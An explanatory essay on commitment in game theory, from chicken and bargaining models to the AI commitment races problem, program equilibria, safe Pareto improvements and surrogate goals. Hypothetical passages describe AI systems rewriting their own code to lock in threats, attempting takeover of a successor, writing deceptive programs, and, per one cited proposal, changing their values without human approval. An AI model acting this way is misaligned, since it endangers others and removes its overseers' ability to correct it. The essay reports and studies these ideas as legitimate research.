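- keeping: (1 − d)(−0.1) + d(−1) = −0.1 − 0.9d

These are equal when d = 11/101, or about 11%. Both drivers then throw out their wheels and crash in 1.2% of encounters. In another 79% neither does, and they crash one time in a hundred. The total chance of a crash is about 2%, up from 1% when neither could throw out a wheel, and each driver's expected payoff falls from −0.1 to about −0.2. Both drivers are therefore worse off when both can commit, although either would gain from being the only one who could.

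An earlier chance to commit makes this worse. Suppose the night before, each driver can fit a device that will eject the wheel the next day, and in the morning each sees whether the other has fitted one. That adds another round of chicken, with −0.2 in the top left cell, and the expected payoff falls to −0.29. With ten rounds of commitment before the drive, it is about −0.8, and the chance of a crash is 8%. As the number of rounds grows, the expected payoff approaches −1, which is what a driver gets by giving up.

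These figures apply when nothing distinguishes the two drivers. If both already know that Ann is the one who throws away her wheel, Ben keeps his and nobody crashes.

### Bargainers who might be bound

In a negotiation, people choose how much to demand as well as whether to commit. The economist Vincent Crawford published the first formal model of the problem in 1982. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) uses a slightly simpler version in which two people divide a pie of size 1. Each announces a demand without knowing the other's. If the demands add up to no more than 1, both people get what they asked for and share anything left over. Otherwise, each person either sticks to their own demand or accepts what the other has offered. If both stick, both get nothing.

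Backing down has a cost, which nobody knows when they make their demands. In the simplest case, it is either zero or, with probability q, more than the whole pie. A bargainer with the high cost is bound, because no offer could make up for it. In Crawford's model each side learns only its own cost, while Dutta also considers disputes in which both costs become public. He gives the example of Anna Hazare, an Indian campaigner who made demands about an anti-corruption bill that the government rejected. At first nobody could tell which side the public would take. After huge crowds turned out for Hazare, he could not back down without losing credibility with them. The government had less sympathy to lose, and it gave way.

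When the costs become public, an equal split can break down. Suppose Ben demands half of the pie, and Ann considers demanding nearly all of it.

- If she turns out to be bound and he doesn't, he accepts the crumbs, and she gains almost half a pie. The chance of this is q(1 − q).
- If both are bound, she loses the half she could have had. The chance of this is q².
- If she isn't bound, she can accept his offer at no cost and still have half.

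If q is 1/4, the first case has a probability of 19% and the second 6%, so the large demand is worth making. The same is true whenever q is below 1/2. Dutta proves that every equilibrium then includes some chance of deadlock, whether the costs are public or private. Crawford had already found this for private costs when q is small. Some chance of deadlock is unavoidable when people are rarely bound because an excessive demand is then easiest to take back, which tempts both sides to make one.

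The result depends on the cost of backing down being either nothing or prohibitive. Dutta also studies costs that can take any value in between, which both sides learn with a tiny error. Moderate demands then have an advantage, because the more Ann demands, the harder it is for Ben to back down. If backing down would cost him 0.3, he will accept an offer of 0.4 but would prefer deadlock to 0.2. Dutta proves that if both sides face the same cost, they never end in deadlock. If their costs are independent, they avoid deadlock as long as those costs tend to be at least as high as they would be if all values were equally likely.

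Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) reach a bleaker conclusion in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*. In their model, a negotiator can pay a small fee to attempt a binding commitment. To find out what rational negotiators might do, they rule out every strategy that does worse than some other strategy whatever the opponent does, then repeat the process with those that remain. If commitments never fail, three outcomes survive. In two of them one side takes everything, and in the third there is a high probability of conflict. If attempts succeed with a probability q below 1, only one outcome survives, and it ends in conflict with probability q², which is 81% when attempts succeed 90% of the time. As Dutta describes it, both sides demand the whole pie.

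A small chance of failure eliminates the two peaceful outcomes because it gives the side that would have given in a reason to commit too. If Ann's commitment to taking everything is certain to hold, Ben gains nothing by committing as well, and he saves the fee by staying out. But suppose that each attempt fails one time in ten, and that negotiators who are both free split the pie equally. If Ben commits too, there is a 9% chance that his commitment holds and hers doesn't, which gives him the whole pie instead of half and is worth 4.5% of the pie to him on average. If both commitments hold, he gets nothing, just as he would have by giving in. *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), an earlier working paper, concluded that the only workable alternative to costly conflict was for one side to have far more authority than the other.

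In chicken, Ben risks more by resisting, because his payoff from a crash is 9 lower than from swerving. Suppose a driver who pulls at the steering wheel gets it off with probability s, and Ann is certain to try. With the payoffs in the table above, Ben gains by trying too only if s is below 11/101, the same 11% as before. If s is higher, he does better to leave his wheel alone, and Ann can win without a crash. Ellingsen and Miettinen's result therefore seems to apply better to a lost sale, which may be no worse than selling for nothing, than to a war that would ruin both sides.

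Extremely unreliable commitments do little harm. Tatur proves in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that as the power to commit shrinks towards zero, every equilibrium of his model approaches the generalized Nash bargaining solution. The ordinary Nash solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains from agreeing, and the generalized version can give one side's gain more weight. Unreliable commitments can do more harm when a deal needs the consent of a whole group. Miettinen and Vanberg find in *Commitment and conflict in multilateral bargaining* that under this unanimity rule there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the gains, and that every equilibrium wastes some if commitments are likely enough to fail.

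People in an experiment did much better than these models would suggest. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs divided 12 euros. One player proposed a division and the other accepted or refused it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, both players could first bind themselves, simultaneously and irrevocably, to a minimum share. The theory predicted that responders would demand 10 euros and that proposers would not commit, because they had nothing to gain from it. Instead, both mostly committed to about half. In the later rounds, almost no money was lost to disagreement, while pairs who could not commit were still failing to agree.

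These commitments could not fail, so the experiment does not test the result about q². The players also had an obvious compromise, which was to split the 12 euros equally. Chlaß and Miettinen think people's willingness to return fair treatment and their concern for equal opportunities best explain the results. Negotiators who care about neither, or who disagree about what is fair, might do worse.

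### The commitment races problem

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that advanced AI systems might rush to commit themselves before they knew enough to do it wisely. A commitment race is a situation in which each agent gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to.

He begins with agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how the situation arose. He calls them consequentialists, in a narrower sense than philosophers usually intend. Such an agent is a bully, because it will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It is also a coward, because it gives in to credible threats. It considers only what it can gain or lose from now on, not whether the other side had a right to threaten it.

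A concern for reputation usually limits both tendencies. Even a consequentialist schoolchild will not hand over her lunch money if doing so would lead to a year of bullying. But reputation may not be enough when the stakes are very high or when nobody else is watching. Kokotajlo adds that early commitments can be advantageous even in repeated games. If two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely dictate what the other does, so each wants to commit first.

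By "first" he means first in the order in which agents learn about each other and make up their minds, which may differ from the order in which they act. Suppose Ann's programmers have built her to throw out her wheel on Wednesday, whatever happens. On Monday, Ben learns this by reading her code. He could throw out his own wheel at once, two days before her, but that would only cause a crash, so he keeps it and gives way. Ann wins because Ben learned about her commitment before making his own, whereas she never had to take his into account.

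Agents that can predict each other therefore have a reason to commit before they learn much. An AI system that can rewrite its own code could do this thoroughly by becoming updateless, which Kokotajlo compares to making a whole set of commitments at once. It would then follow the policy that looked best when it made the change, even if it had given that policy little thought. It also could not bluff an opponent that could follow its reasoning.

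If Ann expects to lose by waiting, it makes no difference to her whether Ben is immovable because he has already committed himself or for some other reason. The same limit therefore applies, and she should commit blindly if she thinks the chance that he has already committed is below 2/11, or about 18%. Ben can make the same calculation about her.

In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems both want to resist bullying. After thinking briefly about game theory, each rewrites itself to severely punish anyone who makes unfair demands, but they define "unfair" slightly differently. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. When they meet many years later, they go to war because of this difference.

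The difference between these two standards can be large. Suppose Ann and Ben have 100 acres to divide, but Ann can farm only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 acres each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ann 33 and Ben 67, which is two thirds of the most each could use. If Ann has committed to punish anyone who leaves her less than 50 acres, and Ben to punish anyone who leaves him less than 67, their demands add up to 117 acres. Any division of the 100 acres then leads to a fight, even though neither is trying to take advantage of the other.

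One objection is that an intelligent system would see this danger and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early is also pressure to commit while still ignorant. He compares the problem to the centipede game, in which both players benefit from letting a pot of money grow, but each does better by taking it just before the other does. The agents would all be better off if they took more time to learn and think, but each is afraid that another will commit first while it waits.

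Another objection is that people rarely fight costly battles over threats, so AI systems might not either. Kokotajlo thinks people avoid such battles partly because they are bad at keeping commitments. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but could not carry out the threat. An AI system might be able to make such a threat binding by changing its code. It might also be harder to retaliate against than a person, or have no reason to protect its reputation. He adds that people do fight such battles, especially where there is no government to stop them.

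Kokotajlo described his claims as strong, vague and weakly held, and he was not certain that the problem was serious. The bargaining models don't prove that it is. They show that rational negotiators can reach deadlock under particular rules. His argument also assumes that AI systems will care only about future consequences, be able to bind themselves permanently, and know enough about one another for a commitment to matter. If Ann can't find out what Ben has committed to, he gains nothing by hurrying to commit.

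### Learning against strategic advantage

Martín Soto, who had worked on updateless theory with Demski, argued in 2024 that updateless agents have not escaped the race, even though they do not give in to every threat they learn about. In his view, updateless agents face a trade-off between the benefits of learning and the strategic advantage of not reacting to what they learn.

He illustrates this with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, a stranger asks Ann for $100. If it lands tails, the stranger gives her $1,000, but only if she would have paid had it landed heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth (−$100 + $1,000)/2 = $450. Once she has seen heads, paying only costs her $100. An updateless Ann pays anyway, because she still gives the tails outcome the same weight as before the toss.

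Instead of a coin, the bet could depend on a mathematical fact that Ann doesn't yet know, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. If she works it out and lets the answer guide her, she can no longer make the bet. But the same fact might be useful elsewhere, and she can't foresee every case in which she will want to use or ignore a fact.

If Ann bases her choice in chicken on what Ben will do, he can win by committing himself to driving straight, but if she drives straight regardless, she will crash if he has done the same. Even thinking carefully about what Ben is likely to do gives her information that she might react to in a way he can exploit. Soto imagines an agent that notices this danger after a few seconds' thought and commits to aggression to avoid thinking any further. If both agents start by assuming that the other is probably timid, both commit and they crash.

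Soto argues that Ben could influence Ann in the same way even if she learned everything first and decided afterwards which facts to use, because that decision would itself depend on everything she had learned. If she instead chooses the facts beforehand, she has to do so without knowing how useful each will be.

Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents never need to avoid information, because they respond to it as their earlier selves would have wanted. He argued that if an agent suffers merely because it has learned something, someone must be deliberately punishing it for learning, and the punisher should end up worse off for doing so.

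Soto agreed that an updateless agent can read anything it likes, but said it is difficult to decide which facts should change its actions. The agent has to decide this from its prior, the probabilities it began with, and agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash. This seems to answer Yudkowsky's objection. Ann's and Ben's plans may each be perfectly consistent with their own beliefs at the start, but the two will still crash if each was wrong about the other.

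Another suggestion is that agents be updateless about observations but learn freely from calculations, so that they never have a reason to stop thinking. Soto doubts that the two kinds of information can always be separated. Even if they can, some other agent might ignore the results of its own calculations to gain an advantage over those that don't. The suggestion's proponent was willing to accept some losses of this kind because the alternative looked so messy.

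Soto gives reasons to think the trade-off is fundamental, but he has not proved that every possible agent faces it in a serious form. He mentions unpublished mathematical work in which updateless policies do well in the long run, assuming there are not too many facts that an agent is better off not learning. He also thinks most subjects may be safe to learn about in practice.

### Changing a commitment that ignorance produced

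An agent that commits early may also overlook an important possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) what the agent should do when it later thinks of that possibility. Their main example is a game of chicken against a perfect predictor, and it fits Ann and Ben's payoffs.

Suppose Ann has a policy of never yielding to drivers who throw out their wheels. She expects Ben to predict this and keep his wheel, which would give her a payoff of 0. It has not occurred to her that some drivers throw out their wheels no matter what she would do. Macé and colleagues call such a driver crazy. Then Ben comes towards her without a wheel, and she realizes that crazy drivers exist.

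If Ann is closed-minded, she keeps to her policy and crashes. An open-minded Ann instead asks what probability she should have given crazy drivers at the outset, had she thought of them, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. As with the drivers whom a policy of refusing could not deter, she should yield if the probability is above 1/10, so she swerves if she thinks it should have been one half. She is still updateless, because she only corrects the list of possibilities she started with and doesn't use the missing wheel as evidence about which kind of driver Ben is.

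But her open-mindedness gives an ordinary Ben a way to win. If he can predict that she will swerve once she thinks of crazy drivers, he can throw out his wheel to make her think of them. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Ann would have deterred him and got 0.

Ann could decide to be open-minded except when somebody might exploit it. In this game, she would then refuse to yield and crash into every crazy driver. Macé and colleagues use the example to show that the best policy by an agent's corrected probabilities is not always safe from this kind of exploitation. They think Ann should choose the best policy and accept that ordinary drivers will sometimes exploit her.

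Their conclusion that the two aims can conflict is secure, since a single example is enough to establish it. They leave mostly open the harder question of how an agent should work out the probabilities it ought to have had. They also point out that an open-minded agent may want to make itself closed-minded, for example because other agents find a fixed policy easier to predict. That would bring back the pressure to commit early.

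Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives another reason for an agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) not to keep the same probabilities forever. Suppose the stranger with the coin comes back every week, asks Ann for another $100, and says he is still using the original toss. By her original probabilities, each bet is as good as the first, so she keeps paying. After a year she has paid $5,200 over one toss she knows she lost. Demski wants an agent to be able to learn from a case like this without giving up the advantages of commitment. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a summary he edited in May 2026, still describes this combination as something the approach "seeks" to achieve. Soto doubts that the approach removes the trade-off, and sees it as a way to work out which partial commitments are likely to be safe.

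### Whether capable agents would avoid the race

Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to be clever enough to avoid outcomes that leave everyone worse off. Kokotajlo replied that he hopes so, but an AI system might already be caught in the race by the time it can redesign itself. The simple kind of consequentialism he describes works well when an agent is alone, and in many situations with other agents too, so perhaps nothing would force a system to abandon it earlier.

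Soto replies that intelligence doesn't make every task easier. Improving a Go program makes it more likely to beat a human, but not a copy of itself. As agents become more capable, they may find better ways to cooperate, and also better ways to cheat one another out of a little more. He put the chance that most superintelligent agents will coordinate easily, without falling into commitment races, below 50%. This is a personal estimate, and the comparison with Go supports it only partly, because one Go player has to lose, while both drivers in chicken gain by avoiding a crash.

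It is also unclear which agents would survive. An agent that relies entirely on its opponents being timid will do very well until it meets another like itself. One that always adapts avoids crashes but may lose most of what it has to bullies. Soto does not claim to know which effect would be stronger in AI training or in contests between AI systems.

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, is less confident than Yudkowsky that commitment races have a good solution even in principle. He has thought about the problem on and off for years, and his doubt is some evidence that updateless theory does not already contain the answer, though not that no answer exists.

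*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted on LessWrong in April 2025 (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), originally proposed that a side can resist a distant opponent's influence by committing itself before it simulates that opponent. A threat achieves nothing against someone who is already bound to resist it. But the opponent can also commit before it simulates anyone, and the two commitments may then conflict. Four days after publishing the post, its author added a note about a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument, but still thought the proposal might work in a more limited way, by preventing a disaster if both sides race and their demands turn out to overlap slightly.

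Even if a superintelligent system would handle commitments well, people or less capable systems might make the important ones before it exists. A government could give an AI system a fixed rule about which demands to punish, much as the Soviet leader in *Dr. Strangelove* installed a doomsday machine before telling anyone about it. A wiser successor would then be unable to back out of that commitment.

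## Conditional commitments and other ways to avoid the crash

Ann and Ben could avoid a crash by tossing a coin before they drive. If it lands heads, Ann goes straight and Ben swerves, and if it lands tails, they do the reverse. Each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0, compared with −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium.

### Coins, laws and excuses

Nobody has to enforce the result of the toss. Once the coin lands heads, Ben expects Ann to go straight, so he loses 1 by obeying the coin and 10 by ignoring it. If Ann swerved, she would just give up her win. The economist Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974 under the name correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, each player does best by following a signal as long as the other does.

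The signal can also be partly private. Suppose a referee draws one of eleven cards and tells each driver only their own instruction. On one card, Ann's instruction is to go straight and Ben's is to swerve. Another card reverses these, and the other nine have both drivers swerve. If Ben is told to swerve, he knows the referee drew one of ten cards and that Ann goes straight on only one of them, a 10% chance that is exactly enough to make him willing to swerve. Both drivers then swerve 82% of the time, about as often as in the mixed equilibrium, but they never crash.

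The difficulty is getting both drivers to accept the coin. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that a driver who expects to win has no reason to accept a fair toss. If Ann thinks there is more than a 10/11 chance (about 91%) that Ben will swerve, she expects more than 0 from driving straight. If he is equally confident about her, both refuse the coin and crash. Either might also pretend to be confident in order to hold out for a better deal.

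If a convention existed before the dispute, the players don't have to agree on one on the spot. A traffic light works much like the coin, and drivers obey it without first discussing who deserves to go. Many animals also settle contests over territory by convention. Usually the occupant fights and the intruder retreats, but in one species of spider the occupant leaves when an intruder appears. Either rule prevents fights as long as both animals follow the same one and agree on which is the occupant. Such a rule can fail when two governments claim the same island, because each may think of itself as the occupant.

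Schelling was also interested in laws, customs and excuses that let a player decline a challenge without seeming weak. In his everyday version of chicken, a driver who gives way teaches others to expect it, but one who stops at a red light teaches them only that she obeys red lights. Such an excuse protects her reputation only if bold drivers use it too, since otherwise using it would show that she was timid. It doesn't stop someone who wants the contest, but it helps when both sides would rather not play and neither wants to admit it first, as long as neither has already made an irreversible commitment, such as throwing out the steering wheel.

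### Programs that read each other

Agents that share no laws or customs might still be able to make their commitments depend on each other. Ann could bind herself to swerve if Ben is bound to swerve too, instead of binding herself to go straight. Such commitments can easily become circular. If Ann commits to doing whatever Ben does, and Ben commits to doing the opposite of what Ann does, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments.

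In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz avoided this problem by having each player submit a program. Because a program is text, each one can read the other before it chooses an action. He allowed only programs without loops, so that they would always finish. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. The basic trick is for a program to recognize a copy of itself. According to *Program equilibrium*, a researcher named Howard had shown in 1988 that this was possible in the language BASIC.

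Suppose Ann and Ben both submit the program "swerve if the other program is identical to mine, otherwise go straight". The programs are identical, so both swerve and each driver gets 0. If Ann submitted anything else, Ben's program would go straight, and she would get −1 at best. The same is true for Ben, so neither gains by changing programs. Mutual swerving is therefore an equilibrium outcome, which it was not in the original game.

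But if Ben's version has one extra space in it, each program finds a difference and goes straight, and Ann and Ben crash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) quotes a program of the same kind for the prisoner's dilemma, in which a mismatch makes both players defect. They would probably have defected anyway, so the typing error does them little harm, whereas in chicken it produces the worst possible outcome. If Ben has submitted either the same program or a slightly different version, Ann should use hers only if she is at least 90% sure that they match. Otherwise she does better with a program that always swerves.

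A milder program, which goes straight only one time in ten when it finds a difference, would be safer. If Ann submits anything other than a copy, she gets −0.1 against it, which is still worse than the 0 she gets with a copy, so the draw remains an equilibrium. An extra space in one program then lowers each driver's payoff by 0.1 instead of 10. But the milder program deters bullies less. If more than one driver in ten has a program that always swerves, Ann does better by always going straight than by using the mild program.

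*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves that conditional commitments in a two-player game can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee alone. Ann can guarantee −1 by swerving, so the theorem covers the draw, the coin toss and a win for either driver. It also covers an arrangement in which they crash 9% of the time and otherwise draw, which gives each of them −0.9 on average. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* proves a more general theorem for programs whose payoffs shrink the longer they run.

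The theorem shows which outcomes could be stable, but not which one the players will reach. As *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes, a program may ignore what it reads, so every pure equilibrium of the original game is still available. One such equilibrium is "always go straight" against "always swerve".

Players can crash even when their programs can read each other. DiGiovanni and colleagues show this with two AI assistants trying to schedule a meeting, and the same reasoning applies to chicken. Suppose Ann thinks that Ben has probably submitted "go straight, unless the other program always goes straight". Her best reply is a program that always goes straight. If Ben believes the same about her, both submit "always go straight", and they crash because each program goes straight whatever it reads in the other.

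### More forgiving programs

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the opponent's program instead of comparing its text. These programs therefore respond in the same way to any two opponents that behave identically.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, designed a simple program of this kind. Adapted to chicken, it swerves without running the other program in a small share of cases, say 1%, and otherwise does whatever the other program does against it. When two of these meet, Ann's runs Ben's, which runs Ann's again, and so on. Each level has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so it lasts about 100 levels on average. The chain always ends with a swerve, which every program back up the chain copies. This works even if the two programs are written quite differently.

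A bully who always goes straight crashes into this program 99% of the time. Someone who goes straight very rarely could exploit the other 1%, but with Ann and Ben's payoffs they could gain at most a few millionths of a point. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes another approach, a program called FairBot that cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. The paper also says that program equilibrium faces serious practical hurdles. It uses language models that interpret each other's policies approximately and do not need to prove anything.

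Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can play games in which they submit programs instead of actions. They measured how well leading models could predict and classify programs, then had models write programs for repeated contests in pairs and in evolving populations. Some programs were cooperative, some maximized their own payoff, and some were deceptive. The deceptive programs suggest that an opponent may be able to read a program without understanding what it will do.

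All of these designs also assume that the program a player shows is the one that will drive the car. Ben could show Ann a program that swerves and then install another. This is hard to rule out for a company or a government, which acts through people as well as written rules. Running the opponent's program in advance reduces the need to understand its code, but it does not help if that program is a fake.

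### Refusing unfair demands at random

A player can also resist bullying without matching the opponent's program or even sharing its idea of fairness. Yudkowsky has proposed refusing unfair demands just often enough that the opponent does not gain by making them.

Suppose Ann and Ben have 10 to divide and Ann thinks 5 each is fair. Ben demands 7. If she accepts with a probability just under 5/7, he expects slightly less than 5, so he would have done better to ask for 5. If he demands more than 7, she refuses more often.

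| Ben demands | Ann accepts slightly less than | Ben expects slightly less than | Ann expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.6 |

If Ben sincerely believes that he deserves 6, they still make a deal about five times in six. If the rule were to reject every unfair offer, they never would. He also gains nothing by pretending to have a different idea of fairness, because what he can expect depends only on Ann's. With the acreage in the earlier example, Kokotajlo's two AI systems, which went to war over different definitions of fairness, could have made a deal about three times in four.

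In chicken, the unfair demand is that Ann swerve after Ben has thrown out his steering wheel. If she goes straight with probability r, his expected payoff is (1 − r)(+1) + r(−10) = 1 − 11r, which is below 0, the value of a draw, when r is above 1/11. Going straight slightly more than 9% of the time is therefore enough to make his throw unprofitable.

This greatly reduces Ann's loss when her policy fails. She expects a payoff of about −1.8 against a driver she could not deter, instead of the −10 she gets by always refusing to swerve. Random refusal is better than always yielding if it deters more than 45% of drivers, whereas always refusing must deter more than 90%.

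Ben has to know the policy before he throws out his wheel, and Ann has to know roughly how bad a crash would be for him. If he would lose only 5, she has to go straight more than one time in six. The method also requires Ann's idea of fairness to be moderate. If each of them thinks they deserve 8 out of the 10, Ann accepts Ben's demand less than a quarter of the time.

A more basic objection is that she sometimes has to crash on purpose. When her random number comes up "straight", she would do better by 9 if she swerved, just as she would after any failed threat. A defender can reply that she has to do this only about once in eleven such encounters, and that a program can follow the number without needing a motive. But this reply works only for agents that can bind themselves in advance, or that follow something like updateless decision theory.

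### A harmless substitute for the crash

Another way to help the drivers is to make the crash less harmful. Simply padding the cars doesn't work, because reducing the loss from a collision to 0.5 turns chicken into a prisoner's dilemma. Each driver would then lose 0.5 every time, five times the average loss when a crash could kill them.

Suppose instead that Ann and Ben send self-driving cars in their place. If both cars go straight, they brake at the last moment and flash a red light. The delay costs each owner 0.5. But the owners have built the cars to give the red light the same payoff as a crash, −10. If the cars play the mixed equilibrium, they are as cautious as before and flash their lights 1% of the time. Each owner's expected payoff rises from −0.1 to −0.005.

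This is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents play a game that can make some better off and leaves none worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022 for people who delegate a game to representatives and cannot say how likely each outcome is. The owners don't have to predict how their cars will drive or agree about who ought to win. If the cars would have crashed half the time, they now flash their lights in those cases instead.

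The argument assumes that the cars will drive in the new game as they would have driven in the old one. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) treats this as an explicit assumption about how two games are related. The assumption is plausible here because the two games look identical to the cars, but it would fail if the cars secretly cared about the difference between a wreck and a red light.

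One side can sometimes reduce the harm from a carried-out threat on its own, by adopting a surrogate goal. Suppose Ann's AI system runs a warehouse, and Ben might threaten to burn the warehouse down unless the system pays him. Ann changes the system so that it also aims to protect a worthless clay pot, and is just as likely to pay to save the pot as to save the warehouse. As long as smashing the pot is a little easier for Ben than arson, he will threaten the pot instead. He gets paid as often as before, but if the system refuses and he carries out his threat, Ann loses the pot rather than the warehouse.

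The system has to give in to threats against the pot almost exactly as often as it would to threats against the warehouse. If it gave in less often, Ben would go back to threatening the warehouse, and if it gave in more often, Ann would have made herself easier to exploit.

According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year, and Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar. The Center, a research group in London, now has a program on the subject. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes these improvements as an unusually robust way to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems that can make credible commitments.

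Money can also take the place of the crash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld have the players write down moves on paper instead of making them, after committing to what each combination will mean. Adapted to Ann and Ben, the method works as follows:

1. Each secretly writes "straight" or "swerve". On the road, both will swerve whatever they have written.
2. If only one of them wrote "straight", the other pays that driver 1.
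3. If both wrote "straight", each pays 10 to an outsider.
4. Before they write anything, they sell the outsider the right to this money.

The payoffs are the same as in the original game, apart from the proceeds of the sale, so the drivers have the same reasons to write "straight" or "swerve" as they had to drive straight or swerve. An outsider who expects the mixed equilibrium will pay up to 1% of 20, or 0.2, for the right. The drivers split this equally, so each driver's expected payoff rises from −0.1 to 0, and nobody risks their life.

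The scheme needs an outsider because payments between Ann and Ben alone can't improve every outcome. When one of them wins and the other loses, their payoffs already add up to the most they can get together. The players must not commit to their moves before the sale, since they could then raise the price by promising to be reckless. The outsider must have no influence on what they write, and they should not see the price until afterwards, because it might affect what each expects from the other. The scheme also requires courts or some other way to make people pay.

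Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested the versions without an outsider on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Allowing the players to pay each other made safe improvements available considerably more often than earlier methods did. Random games may not resemble real disputes, though, so the test is better for comparing methods than for predicting how often they would help in practice.

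### Why someone might refuse a safe improvement

An improvement that benefits everyone can still lead each side to demand more. If Ann knows that she will lose only 0.5 in a standoff, she may build a more aggressive car than she would have built if it could really crash. Ben may therefore reject the red light for fear that she will do this. DiGiovanni lists this risk and two others. Opponents who refuse to take part may bargain harder against those who do, and the two sides may insist on different improvements, which would give them a new bargaining problem.

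DiGiovanni and colleagues try to deal with all three through programs that can renegotiate. Each program has a default plan. If both can renegotiate, each works out what the two defaults would lead to together. If the result is bad for both and the programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they stick to their defaults. Two drivers whose default is "always go straight" could avoid a crash this way.

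DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player will prefer a program that guarantees at least the lowest payoff that player could get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In chicken, this lowest payoff is −1, the payoff from giving way, so Ann can never do worse by holding out than she would have done by giving way. The guarantee is no higher because a higher one would reward stubbornness. If Ben expected a draw whenever both drivers held out, he would gain by holding out in cases where he would otherwise have given way.

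Even at −1, holding firm leaves him no worse off than surrendering, so the guarantee is worth having only if the fallback doesn't make the players more aggressive. DiGiovanni proposes that each side take part only if the other side's demands are the same as they would have been had the first side refused. But an AI system could pass this test by demanding 60% of something whether or not its opponent takes part, even if it would have demanded only 50% had it known from the start that there would be no fallback. The prospect of a fallback would then still have raised its demand. Some researchers want a stricter test that would rule this out, and DiGiovanni says it is unclear whether one is needed.

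The results also assume that the players commit at the same time, can check how the other program would have behaved in other circumstances, and do not expect opponents to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni defends the last assumption by suggesting that a player offer the fallback only to opponents who do not bargain harder against players who use it. An opponent who tried to exploit the offer would then lose it. This defense is less reassuring if opponents know only whether a player uses such a program, not its details. A later post from the Center on Long-Term Risk discusses another obstacle, that refusing to take part may signal aggressiveness.

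Even a successful renegotiation may leave a lot of conflict. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of their successor. One demands half the influence, and the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. Through their renegotiation programs, they agree only that both will try to take over without using the device. It would be better to simulate the war and accept the result, or to hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as the war would. But the two sides would have to trust the simulation or agree on the odds.

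An AI system may also have to adopt a surrogate goal before its demands are set. If Ann sets her system's demands before it cares about the clay pot, she may choose higher ones because she knows that she will lose only a pot. DiGiovanni therefore worries that people or early AI systems will accidentally rule out surrogate goals. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a harmless surrogate goal in an emergency when no human can be reached. DiGiovanni recommends an exception for such cases.

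### Commitments that take effect late

Commitment races can end badly even for agents that can make conditional commitments. Each side could promise to withdraw its demand if the other had made an incompatible one. But as DiGiovanni points out, an opponent who knew about this promise could exploit it by demanding more, so each side may prefer not to make it.

A proposal called Boomerang deals with this by delaying every commitment. Players commit through a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records the time of each commitment. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before then, the player has one chance to cancel it, as if a steering wheel thrown from the car flew back to the driver.

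Suppose the delay is one minute. Ann throws out her wheel one second after the start, and Ben throws out his a second later, before he has seen hers go. In ordinary chicken they would now crash. Under the protocol, each has to send the system a sealed decision before the minute is up. Because Ann threw out her wheel first, she has to decide without reference to Ben, while he can write "if Ann doesn't cancel, I cancel". If she keeps her commitment, he automatically gets his wheel back and swerves, so she gets +1 and he gets −1.

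The decisions have to be secret, or the players would race again to announce them first. Each player sends a hash, a string of characters that fixes the decision without revealing it, and discloses the decision only after the deadline. Anyone who learns of the decision earlier can cancel the commitment. If Ann told Ben in advance that she would never cancel, he could cancel her commitment for her.

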